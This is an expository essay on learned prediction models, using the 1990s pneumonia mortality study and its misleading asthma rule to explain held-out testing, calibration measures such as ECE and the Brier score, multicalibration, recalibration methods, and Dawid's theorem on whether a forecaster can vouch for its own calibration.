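# Who judges calibration and causation when a model is learned from data

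## What a learned model gives its user and what it leaves open

A learned model is a prediction rule that an algorithm fits to examples, rather than one a person writes by hand. Banks use learned models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients will get worse. Machine learning is the study of how to build them. For each new case, the user typically gets a score or a probability, such as an 8% chance of death, and someone then has to decide how much to rely on it. That decision is partly statistical, but it is also practical, because people act on the figure and their actions change what happens next.

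A physician who writes the admission guideline "admit anyone over 80 with low blood pressure" can explain it to a colleague in terms of circulation or how fast old people decline. Her explanation may be wrong, but it is about patients. If an algorithm learned the same rule from data, the model's builder can often say only that the rule fitted the examples better than the others the algorithm tried.

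### From examples to a probability

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) is a clear example of the procedure. Cooper and his colleagues wanted to help doctors decide which patients could safely stay at home. They had the records of 14,199 adults from a database covering 78 American hospitals. Each record listed 46 findings (such as age, breathing rate, blood tests, chest X-ray, existing illnesses and asthma) and whether the patient died in hospital, as about 11% did.

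The team fitted eight kinds of model to these records. One was a neural network, which for present purposes is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, the weights. A patient's findings go in, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, bends the sums through a smooth curve and does the same again, until a single number between 0 and 1 comes out. This one had roughly 600 weights. Code a death as y = 1 and a survival as y = 0, and write p for the network's output. Fitting then means choosing weights that make the average squared miss over the n examples small:

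$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The algorithm runs through the examples, shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers E, and repeats. Cooper and colleagues ran 20,000 passes, which took about a day on a workstation of the time. After that, anyone can enter a new patient's findings and read the output as an estimated probability of death.

E contains only findings and outcomes. A regularity lowers E whether it comes from the biology of the lungs or from hospital routine, so the algorithm has no means of selecting the biology over the routine.

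### The held-out test and its assumption

A formula with enough weights can reproduce its examples almost exactly, including their chance patterns, and then predict badly for the next patient. The standard safeguard is the held-out test, in which researchers fit the model on some of the examples and measure its errors on the rest. Cooper and colleagues drew 9,847 records at random for fitting and kept 4,352 for the test.

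For seven of the eight models, at most two patients had died among the tenth of held-out patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 435 people. The error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other over the range the team examined, from the 10% of patients with the lowest predicted risk to the lowest 60%.

Even as a measure of prediction, such a test can give too high a score. Cooper and colleagues disclose two problems with theirs. When they repeated the random split ten times for the neural network, they found that the original 4,352 test patients had been slightly easier to predict than average. Also, the builders of one model, a logistic regression (a standard statistical formula that adds up weighted findings), had chosen its variables using all 14,199 records, including the test cases, which can inflate the score. More data and more careful procedures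 fix problems of this sort.

Testing on held-out cases still assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. In the textbook version, every case is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, P. The average error on the held-out cases then estimates the average error on further draws from P, and the estimate improves as the held-out set grows. But if the model's users meet patients from another distribution, Q, they need the average error under Q, and no number of draws from P will supply it. A random split can't reveal the difference, because it takes both parts of the data from the same records. If those records are odd in some way, both parts share the oddity, and matching it lowers the model's measured error.

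Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, points out that cross-validation, the family of methods that includes the held-out test, assumes independent draws from one distribution and cannot detect when that assumption fails. One of his examples is Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza activity from web searches. It predicted outbreaks well for several years and then suddenly got their timing and intensity wrong. Keevers also describes a partial remedy for data that come in groups, such as pupils within schools. The tester can hold out whole schools, and the score then reflects how the model performs on schools that were not in its training data. The pneumonia team could have held out whole hospitals in the same way. That test would have been stricter, but it would probably still have missed the model's flaw, which came from something hospitals in general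 do.

### The asthma rule

One of the eight methods was a rule learner, a program that searches the examples for if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example: if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5, predict low risk. A person can read such a rule and disagree with it, but nobody can do that with 600 weights.

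The 1997 paper lists asthma among its inputs but does not mention what rule the program learned from it. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the neural networks, described the rule with Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). By their account, the program learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors would not expect asthma, a disease of the airways, to protect anyone from pneumonia.

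*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) describes how the researchers found the rule one night and took it to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors said the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, so a pneumonia patient with asthma would go straight into hospital and possibly into intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and seek help early. Seeking help early and being treated urgently worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

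The 2015 paper states the intensive-care explanation as fact, while in the 2017 version the doctors hedge it with "probably". The hedge seems right, because nobody could have confirmed the explanation from the data the models had. None of the 46 findings recorded what treatment a patient later received. The explanation came from people who knew how hospitals handle asthma.

Some invented figures show why the held-out test missed the problem. Suppose the records contain 1,000 asthma patients, all of whom went to intensive care, and 50 of them died, but 200 would have died if sent home with antibiotics. The death rate among asthma patients is 5%, against 11% overall, so the algorithm assigns them a risk of 5%. A random split puts about 300 of them into the held-out set, where about 15 died, which matches the predicted 5%. If the hospital then uses the model to decide admissions, it sends asthma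 patients home with antibiotics because they count as low risk, and 200 in every 1,000 die, four times the predicted number. The records don't contain this death rate because no asthma patient in them was treated at home.

Caruana and colleagues describe a project in which neural networks were the most accurate models, by a wide margin on one dataset, but the team decided not to use them on patients. They reasoned that if the rule learner had linked asthma to lower risk, the networks surely had too. The researchers knew several ways to repair that fault, but they worried about faults they had not found. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, which would lead a network to rate pregnancy as protective, and nobody could check for this by inspecting the network. They therefore chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but displayed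 it as a negative weight that anyone could see and change.

The worry was justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model, a generalised additive model, to the same 14,199 patients. It gives each finding its own curve and adds up the values, so a reader can inspect each curve separately. The sum is in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. At age 85, the age curve adds 0.35, which brings the sum to −1.85 and the risk to about 13.6%. Asthma lowered the predicted risk, as expected. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which no one had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these effects too, but say that this needs further investigation.

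Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their original paper. Their records covered only patients admitted to hospital, and they state that using the predictions to send patients home requires assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. According to the doctors, asthma patients violate that assumption. Some of the same researchers later studied 2,287 inpatients and outpatients in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). They widened the outcome from death to include severe complications and emergency admission to intensive care for causes such as respiratory failure, so a patient whom intensive care saved from respiratory failure now counted as having a dire outcome.

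### Three questions

The user of the pneumonia model, like the user of any learned model, still has three questions to answer: how far to trust the number it gives, whether the pattern behind that number exists in the world or only in the sample, and what would happen if someone acted on it. A single verdict on whether the model is "accurate" fails to separate these questions, and there is no reason to expect the same judge to be best at answering all three.

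Deciding whether to trust a model's predicted risk is largely a matter of counting outcomes. If a calibrated model gives many patients a 5% risk of death, about 5% of them will die. A program can check this, given enough outcomes from the patients on whom the hospital will use the model. The predicted risks for asthma patients would have passed this check on the old records.

To tell whether a pattern lies in the world or in the sample, one has to know how the records were made. In the same pneumonia data, the risk curve for heart rate is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because of how readings were recorded. The database stores both normal and missing readings as zero, which covers 91% of patients, so no patient has a value in that range. The asthma pattern is harder to classify. It was true of patients in hospital, and it would stay true as long as hospitals kept treating asthma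 as an emergency.

In the 1990s it took doctors at a meeting to explain the asthma rule. Software can now help notice such patterns. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), researchers gave the curves of a pneumonia model to GPT-4, a language model, and asked it to pick out surprising patterns. It found one for creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) reports a harder test, in which a language model could only submit made-up patients to a clinical model and read the predictions. In 96% of blinded runs, it still found flaws that the researchers had planted. A script written for the purpose also found nearly all of them. But when the language model listed unexpected relationships in the clinical models, only about one in nine held up in later patients, which was twice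 the rate for randomly chosen pairs of variables but still a poor basis for treatment. The evidence so far suggests that language models are much better at finding what a clinical model contains than at finding out whether it is true of patients.

The effect of acting on the pattern depends on the action. Caruana notes that an insurer setting aside money for pneumonia claims would want to keep the asthma effect, because its forecast does not alter anyone's treatment and pneumonia patients with asthma do die less often under current care. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs the effect removed or reversed, but records of admitted patients cannot settle how large that correction should be. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that sets the asthma effect to zero, which gives these patients average risk, and calls it conservative because one could argue for a higher risk.

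Randomly assigning pneumonia patients to home or hospital could, in principle, show how that choice affects them, but Cooper and colleagues rule this out because some severely ill people would be sent home to die. They propose randomising the doctors instead, giving only some of them the model's advice, and comparing how the two groups' patients fare and how many stay at home.

Someone must also decide which errors are tolerable, and that decision can rule out the most accurate version of a model. In the results Ambrosino and colleagues report, the version of the rule learner with the highest plain accuracy (89.9%) labelled as low risk 422 of the 451 held-out patients who died. The project's clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the "low risk" group to die. The version that met their limit was 44.6% accurate and would have marked about a third of the patients as candidates for treatment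 at home.

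## Calibration: what a stated probability promises

Nobody can check an 8% risk of death against the one patient who received it, because that patient either dies or survives. A hospital can only check such figures in batches. It collects all the patients to whom the model gave 8% and counts how many died, and it does the same for 9%, 10% and every other figure. If the death rates match the figures all the way up the scale, the model is calibrated. In symbols, write X for a patient's findings, f(X) for the probability the model gives, and Y for the outcome, with 1 for death and 0 for survival. Calibration means that, for every value p that the model gives,

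$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=p) = p$$

The bar stands for "among the cases where", so the formula groups patients only by the model's output. A calibrated model can therefore give the same 8% to two patients with quite different illnesses and prospects.

### A thousand patients

Suppose a model gives 600 patients a 20% risk of death and another 400 a 60% risk. If 120 of the 600 die (20%) and 320 of the 400 die (80%), the model's estimate was right for the 600 as a group and far too low for the 400. Bad luck can't account for the difference, because with a true risk of 60%, the number of deaths among the 400 would almost certainly fall between 210 and 270.

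A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical one. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here one point lies on it, at (0.2, 0.2), and the other well above it, at (0.6, 0.8). As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out, the diagram leaves out how many cases stand behind each point. The usual one-number summary, the expected calibration error (ECE), weights each gap by its group's share of the cases. If group k has n<sub>k</sub> of the N cases, a stated probability p<sub>k</sub> and an observed rate o<sub>k</sub>, then

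$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|o_k - p_k| = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$$

Accuracy is separate from calibration. If the hospital reads any figure above 50% as a prediction of death, the model is right about 480 survivors and 320 deaths, or 80% of patients. Replacing 60% with 80% would make the model perfectly calibrated without changing its accuracy, since no patient would cross the 50% line.

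Ranking patients correctly is also separate from calibration. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a popular score for medical models, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting half. It is about 0.79 for this model, and would be the same if the model had given the two groups 1% and 2%. *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* (2018), a blog post by the company GoodScience, criticizes the habit of reporting AUROC alone because the score is the same whether two patients' predicted risks are 19% and 17% or 90% and 20%.

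### The trouble with ECE

The calculation was easy because the model gave only two different probabilities. Real models give almost every patient a different probability, so too few patients share the same one to estimate a death rate. Testers therefore group nearby probabilities into bins, such as 10% to 20%, and compare the average stated probability in each bin with the observed death rate. The resulting ECE depends on where they set the bin boundaries.

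Wide bins hide errors. Suppose the model had given half of the 600 patients a 15% risk of death and the other half 25%, but 25% of the first half and 15% of the second half died. In a single bin from 10% to 30%, the average stated risk and the death rate would both be 20%, so the ECE would stay at 0.08. With a separate bin for each half, each bin would be off by ten percentage points and the ECE would be 0.14.

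Narrow bins can hold so few cases that chance alone produces gaps between predicted and observed rates. Among ten patients with a true risk of 20%, two deaths are expected, but one or three are common. ECE ignores the direction of these gaps, so they add up instead of cancelling out. With bins like this, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of nearly 0.10 on average. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) used 100 bins with equal numbers of cases, so readers should not compare ECEs between the two papers.

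Whatever bins are used, ECE has the more basic defect that it does not measure resolution, the separation of cases with different outcome rates. A forecaster who gives all 1,000 patients a 44% risk of death has an ECE of 0, because 440 of them die. The forecast is calibrated but useless to a doctor trying to tell which patients are in danger.

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 prediction methods on tables of data with two possible outcomes. One method ignored its inputs and always predicted the average rate. It ranked best on an ECE-type measure of calibration error. The paper also scored the methods by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Only three methods tended to do worse than the constant forecast on log loss.

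### The Brier score and its parts

The score that exposes the constant forecaster comes from meteorology. Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that forecasters had argued about verification for over half a century, partly because they could not agree on a scale for rating forecasts. He proposed the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The pneumonia network's algorithm minimised the same quantity on its training examples.

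Take a group in which every patient gets the figure p<sub>k</sub> and a fraction o<sub>k</sub> die. The average squared miss in that group is

$$o_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-o_k)\,p_k^2 = (p_k-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$$

The first term on the right is the calibration gap, squared. The second is the error that remains even when the figure is right, because a single figure cannot match both the deaths and the survivals. Averaging over all groups, with ō for the overall death rate, gives

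$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Despite its name, reliability measures error, so lower is better. In the example it is 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016. Resolution is 0.6 × 0.24² + 0.4 × 0.36² = 0.0864, and higher is better. Uncertainty is 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.2464. It depends only on the patients, so no forecaster can change it. The Brier score is 0.016 − 0.0864 + 0.2464 = 0.176.

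The constant forecaster has no reliability error and no resolution, so its Brier score is the full 0.2464. It has a better ECE than the model but a much worse Brier score. Anyone choosing a tool for a ward would use the Brier score to decide.

The same algebra explains why a forecaster cannot improve her expected Brier score by stating a probability she doesn't believe. If she believes a patient's risk is q and states p, she expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. ECE is not proper, which is why the constant forecaster can do so well on it. But a model with good resolution can earn a low Brier score even when its probabilities are miscalibrated, so a tester who wants to know about calibration has to look at the score's components separately.

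### Which group does a patient belong to?

The 600 patients who were given a 20% risk of death could consist of 300 with a true death rate of 10% and 300 with a rate of 30%. The deaths would still total 30 + 90 = 120, so the model would still be calibrated for the 600 as a whole. But its figure would be twice the true rate for the first 300 patients and a third below it for the other 300.

| Forecaster | Stated risk of death | ECE | Brier score |
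|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% for 600, 60% for 400 | 0.08 | 0.176 |
| Constant forecaster | 44% for all | 0 | 0.246 |
| Corrected model | 20% for 600, 80% for 400 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Finer model | 10% for 300, 30% for 300, 80% for 400 | 0 | 0.154 |

Three of these forecasters are perfectly calibrated, yet they would give a patient in the low-risk half risks of 44%, 20% and 10%. Each figure is the true death rate of some group to which the patient belongs. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem: a person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates alone do not determine which one is "the" probability for that person. Narrowing the group does not solve the problem, because a group containing only that patient has a rate of 0 or 1, and nobody knows which in advance. The finer model has the better Brier score here, which is a good reason to use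 it, but we can only compare scores for divisions that someone has tried.

In a blog post on calibration and decision-making, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman writes that a doctor may have to defend a particular decision, possibly in court, and that the calibration of the model the doctor used is no evidence that the decision was sound. Hullman adds that some algorithms achieve calibration even on sequences chosen to defeat them, for example by adding noise to their forecasts, which has little to do with judging individual cases well.

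The computer scientists Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) offer a partial answer in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. In their example, a lender gives everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying. The forecast is calibrated for the community, but members who would have repaid are denied loans. The proposed remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. A predictor is multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for each group S and each stated value v, the members of S who got v have an average true probability within α of v, except in sets too small to measure.

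An algorithm can achieve this by repeated correction. It searches for a group and a stated value where the observed rate differs from that value by more than α, changes the value for that group to match the observed rate, and searches again. In the example, it would find the 300 patients with a 10% death rate and lower their figure from 20% to 10%, then raise the figure for the other 300. Each correction lowers the average squared error by the share of patients affected times the squared gap, here 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.003. The error cannot fall below zero, so the search must end. The corrections therefore do not reduce accuracy, at least as measured by the Brier score.

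The collection can't contain every conceivable group, because once the outcomes are in, an auditor can always find a set of patients who did better than predicted, if only by listing the survivors. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues ask how anyone could tell whether the algorithm had neglected such a set or its members were simply lucky. They admit only groups that a fairly simple computation could have picked out beforehand from the recorded data, for instance by combining four attributes. Simplifying each of the 46 findings in the pneumonia records to yes or no gives about 2.6 million such combinations, most of them with too few of the 14,199 patients for a usable death rate. The method therefore needs a minimum group size. The number of examples it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but rises steeply as the groups get smaller.

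A program can check millions of combinations that no committee would think of, and it audits better than a committee where the data define the groups. But people still have to choose the collection of groups, the minimum size and the tolerance, and people decided much earlier what to record. If the two halves of the 600 differ in whether a relative at home can look after them, and the records omit this, no group in the collection will separate them. A commenter under Hullman's post notes that forecasts based on yearly weather statistics can be calibrated over the year and wrong for December. A program can correct that only if the month is among the attributes. The low risk that the pneumonia models predicted for asthma patients would pass any test of this sort.

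Groups can also want something other than calibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The mayor of A still complains, because the forecast chance of rain was 80% on her two sunny days and only 20% on B's eight. She wants sunny days to get the same average forecast in both cities. If the mayors also ask this for rainy days, no calibrated forecaster can satisfy them, except in degenerate cases. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reject the complaint in this case because nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones in advance. Their argument is convincing for weather, but the complaint has more force when the forecasts are about loan applicants and an honest one loses a mortgage because of a false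 alarm. Counting outcomes will not settle whether the complaint should prevail there.

### Recalibration

If a model's probabilities are systematically off, its user can correct them without retraining it. The user takes cases with known outcomes that were not used in training, pairs the model's probability for each case with its outcome, and fits a function g that turns the model's probabilities into corrected ones. The user then reads g(f(X)) instead of f(X). The correction holds only while new cases resemble the ones used to fit g, and a change in the overall death rate is enough to spoil it. The common methods differ in the shape they allow g to take.

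Platt scaling works on the log odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), the scale on which the additive pneumonia model sums its curves. It replaces z with az + b and converts the result back to a probability, choosing the a and b that give the lowest log loss. In the 1,000-patient example, 20% and 60% correspond to z = −1.39 and z = 0.41. With a = 1.55 and b = 0.76, these become −1.39 and 1.39, which convert back to the correct probabilities of 20% and 80%.

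Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability should never get a lower corrected one. It goes through the cases in order of stated probability and replaces those probabilities with observed rates, merging neighbours wherever the rate would fall. If three groups of equal size, in order of rising stated probability, have death rates of 12%, 25% and 19%, the first gets 12% and the other two get 22%. According to a summary in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Platt scaling suits S-shaped distortions, whereas isotonic regression can correct any distortion that keeps the order of the cases but overfits more easily. Another drawback is that merging gives the same corrected probability to patients whose stated probabilities differed.

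Temperature scaling divides z by a single adjustable number, T. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves it away. When a model chooses among many classes, the method divides all the class scores by T before converting them to probabilities, so the top-scoring class stays the same and accuracy does not change.

Temperature scaling works poorly on the 1,000 patients because one group's probability should rise and the other's should stay the same, and no single T can do both. The T with the lowest log loss, about 0.85, changes 20% to 16% and 60% to 62%. The ECE rises from 0.08 to 0.095 while the Brier score falls slightly, from 0.176 to 0.174, so whether the method helped depends on the measure. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling also failed on real data, for models that predict which telephone customers will leave. The training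 had given extra weight to the rarer outcome, which distorted the probabilities, and temperature scaling did not correct them. Isotonic regression did best on four of the five models.

That result comes from one dataset, and broader comparisons are less favorable to isotonic regression. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) ran dozens of methods through nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing a trained model with a dataset. It judged methods by how much they lowered the Brier score. This avoids the score's drawback, because g uses only the model's output and cannot separate patients to whom the model gave the same output, so any improvement must come from calibration. Methods that sort cases into bins tended to do well on ECE but often made the predictions worse overall. For two-outcome tasks, Platt-style logistic curves did best, provided that they took the log odds as input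 rather than the raw probabilities.

The benefit of recalibration varied widely. On two-outcome image tasks, the uncorrected models beat fewer than a fifth of the competing recalibration methods on average. On tables of data with older kinds of model, they beat about half, so recalibrating was hardly worthwhile. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that Platt scaling lowered log loss in 49.8% of their cases, while beta calibration, which uses a more flexible logistic curve, did so in 67.1%. The strongest models seldom benefited. They acknowledge that part of the harm may have come from the smaller training set, since they took the calibration cases out of the training data. Berta and colleagues avoided this problem by working from stored predictions, but they also found no method that consistently improved the older models' probabilities on tables of data. It is worth keeping a third set of cases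 to check whether the corrected probabilities beat the original ones.

### Neural networks since 2017

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling well known in 2017, when they reported that neural networks had become badly overconfident. Most of their networks classified images, and they checked only the probability of the class the network chose. By this test, 80% of the images a network labels with 80% confidence should have the right label, which is a weaker condition than calibration for every class. On a collection with 100 kinds of object, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for an old five-layer design. Guo and colleagues suspected that large networks became overconfident because they can keep lowering their log loss by becoming more confident, even after they get nearly all their training examples right, but they did not claim to have shown the cause. Temperature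 scaling, which adjusts one number, reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A method that adjusts about 10,000 numbers overfitted the calibration cases and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

The idea that accurate networks are overconfident has persisted, but it came from older networks and does not describe all newer ones. Minderer and colleagues examined 180 image models in 2021 and found that some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reported underconfidence in still newer designs, which were right more often than their stated confidence implied. One of these, ConvNeXt, labelled 86.2% of test images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while an older network labelled 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the older network's to 0.021, which left ConvNeXt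 both more accurate and better calibrated.

Little of this carried over to medicine. On four collections of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which interpret an image by combining small local patterns, were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation, and recalibration helped less on three of the four. On heavily corrupted photographs, recalibrating one of the newer networks made its calibration worse. Over eight years, researchers have found successive generations of image networks to be overconfident, well calibrated and underconfident. A hospital that buys one therefore has to measure its calibration on the hospital's own images. Language models, which can state their confidence in words, need separate treatment.

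### When a calibrated figure is enough to act on

Suppose the risks in the example are those of patients left at home, admission removes the risk entirely, and the hospital counts each admission as a loss of 15 and each death as a loss of 100. The average loss from sending home a patient with risk p is then 100p, so the hospital should admit anyone whose risk is above 15%. If the figures are calibrated and the hospital knows nothing else about its patients, no other rule has a lower average loss. The same holds for any other pair of losses, with a different threshold. GoodScience emphasizes that users with different stakes need different thresholds but can all use the same probability, whereas a bare "high risk" label has one user's stakes built into it.

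Miscalibration does harm only when it moves someone across a decision threshold. The model gave those 400 patients a probability of 60% when it should have given 80%. A hospital that admits patients above 15% would admit them all either way, but an intensive-care unit that accepts only patients above 70% would turn them all away because of the error, even though the ECE is 0.08 in both cases.

The guarantee no longer holds once the user has information that the model lacks. Using the calibrated 20%, the hospital admits all 600 patients at a cost of 9,000, because sending them all home would cost 12,000. A doctor who can recognise the low-risk half sends those 300 home and admits the rest, which costs 3,000 + 4,500 = 7,500. Hullman observes that hospitals keep an expert in the loop largely because they hope for such gains, and that they could automate the decision if experts merely followed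 the model. She cites Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, who showed that predictions calibrated on the model's information do not always allow a better-informed user to find the best policy.

Part of the difficulty is combining the model's probability with the expert's own judgment. A doctor who sees a patient breathing fast may want to raise the model's 20% risk of death to 30%. But the pneumonia models already took breathing rate as an input, so she may be counting it twice, and she can't tell from the figure alone what went into it. To adjust it properly, she would need the death rate among patients who have the same predicted risk and are also breathing fast. That is a narrower reference class, and often no one has kept records for it. Hullman herself calls the expert's advantage a "folk belief" and leaves open whether the evidence supports it.

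## Whether a forecaster can vouch for its own calibration

A hospital that wants to know whether a model is calibrated has to collect outcomes and compare them with the model's forecasts. It can't rely on a forecaster's assessment of her own calibration, even if she sees the same outcomes. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician A. P. Dawid (1982) proved that a forecaster who strictly follows the rules of probability will always be certain that she will be well calibrated in the long run, however bad her record is so far.

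### The forecaster who cannot doubt herself

Each evening, Dawid's forecaster states the probability of rain tomorrow, and the next day she learns whether it rained. She is a Bayesian, so she starts with a probability for every possible course of events, and each forecast is her probability of rain given everything she has seen so far. She is also coherent, which means nobody can combine bets she considers fair into one she is certain to lose. Coherence doesn't require sensible opinions. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane points out that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent.

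To test a forecaster's calibration, an examiner picks a set of days and compares the share that were rainy with her average forecast for them. The examiner may use any rule that selects or rejects each day by the evening before, using only what the forecaster knows by then, including her forecast. The rule could select days with a forecast near 30%, or days that follow a wet day, but not dry days, because that would use the outcome and make almost anyone look badly calibrated.

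The theorem covers every rule of this kind that keeps picking days forever. The forecaster believes with probability one that, over the picked days, the share of rainy days and her average forecast will converge. If the rule picks the days with forecasts near 30%, she is therefore certain that she will be calibrated at 30% in the long run, and the same is true for every other forecast value.

The proof starts from the daily discrepancy, Y<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>, where Y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and p<sub>i</sub> is the forecast. By her own probabilities, its expected value is zero whatever happened before, because p<sub>i</sub> already takes all of that into account. The discrepancies therefore behave like the winnings from a series of fair bets (a martingale, in mathematical language), and an examiner who must choose each bet before seeing its result can't tilt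 them. One discrepancy has a variance of at most 1/4, so over the first k selected days

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}(Y_i-p_i)\right) \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

The standard deviation of the average discrepancy between forecasts and outcomes is at most five percentage points after 100 selected days and half a point after 10,000. Dawid extends this to show that the average discrepancy converges to zero with probability one, but every probability in the argument is the forecaster's own.

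Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. By her own probabilities, the results are independent tosses of a fair coin. The maximum then exceeds her figure on 80 of the first 100 days. The chance of a fair coin landing heads that often is less than one in a billion. She may name a higher temperature the next evening, but she has to regard that one as an even bet too. She also cannot coherently recalibrate. If it rained on only 20% of the days when she gave a 30% chance of rain, and she therefore decides to say 20% whenever she would have said 30%, she holds two probabilities for the same event on the same information, because she already knew her record when she arrived at 30%.

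Dawid called the implications for the theory of coherence "destructive". Forecasters are seldom perfectly calibrated, and no realistic forecaster would be certain that she was. Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, forbids giving probability zero to anything that might happen, but under the theorem a coherent forecaster must give probability zero to being miscalibrated.

Kadane accepted the theorem but found the certainty reasonable. To hold the probabilities the theorem requires, a person would have to foresee every possible observation and discovery, including new theories of the weather, and decide in advance how each would change her forecasts, which nobody can do. No finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about the infinite long run.

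The first of these points is a stronger defence for people than for software. A program that turns any past record into a forecast has, in effect, fixed all those probabilities in advance. In Dawid's example, a program treats the weather as a coin of unknown bias and, after r rainy days out of n, forecasts rain with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2). If dry and wet days strictly alternate, the forecasts settle near 50% and it rains on half the days, so the program is calibrated. But an examiner who looks only at days after a wet day will find that it never rains on them. The program gave this pattern probability zero and will never detect it, because its formula uses only the number of rainy days and the total number of days.

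Dawid thought the dilemma harmless for such systems. People use a program for medical diagnosis only while it seems to work, and they change or discard it when its predictions conflict with the facts. Its users hold the doubt that the program can't represent. He recommended that people treat their own probabilities in the same tentative way, though he admitted that this is incoherent and might not improve their forecasts.

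### An adversary who controls the snow

Dawid left open whether a coherent forecaster could, by correcting herself as she went along, become calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. Oakes showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that none can. For any forecasting method, one can describe weather in which the chance of rain always differs from the forecast, so that it rains on, say, 80% of the days given a 30% chance.

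Dawid replied with a simpler construction, which Gordon Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) retells using snow forecasts. An adversary reads each forecast and makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%. It therefore snows on every day with a low forecast and never on a day with a high one. At least one of these two groups of days keeps growing forever, and its average forecast is always at least 50 points away from the observed rate. Vovk and Shafer's *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (2005) traces the argument back at least to Putnam in 1963.

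Forecasts can change patients' outcomes, though they do not change real weather. Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon (2024), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, list preventive medicine among the fields in which predictions change later data. If a hospital gives intensive care to everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and saves them all, it makes those high forecasts miscalibrated, as the adversary does.

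The adversary's sequence can be easy to predict for somebody else. If the forecaster is a computer program, a second program can run it, read off its forecast and predict the opposite with certainty. The second program will be right every day. (Another adversary could defeat the second program in turn.)

The statistician Mark Schervish showed that every forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences, and that there are uncountably many on which all computable forecasters fail. He concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability". Dawid answered that any computable Bayesian forecaster gives the sequences on which all computable forecasters fail a total probability of zero, so in that sense they must be rare.

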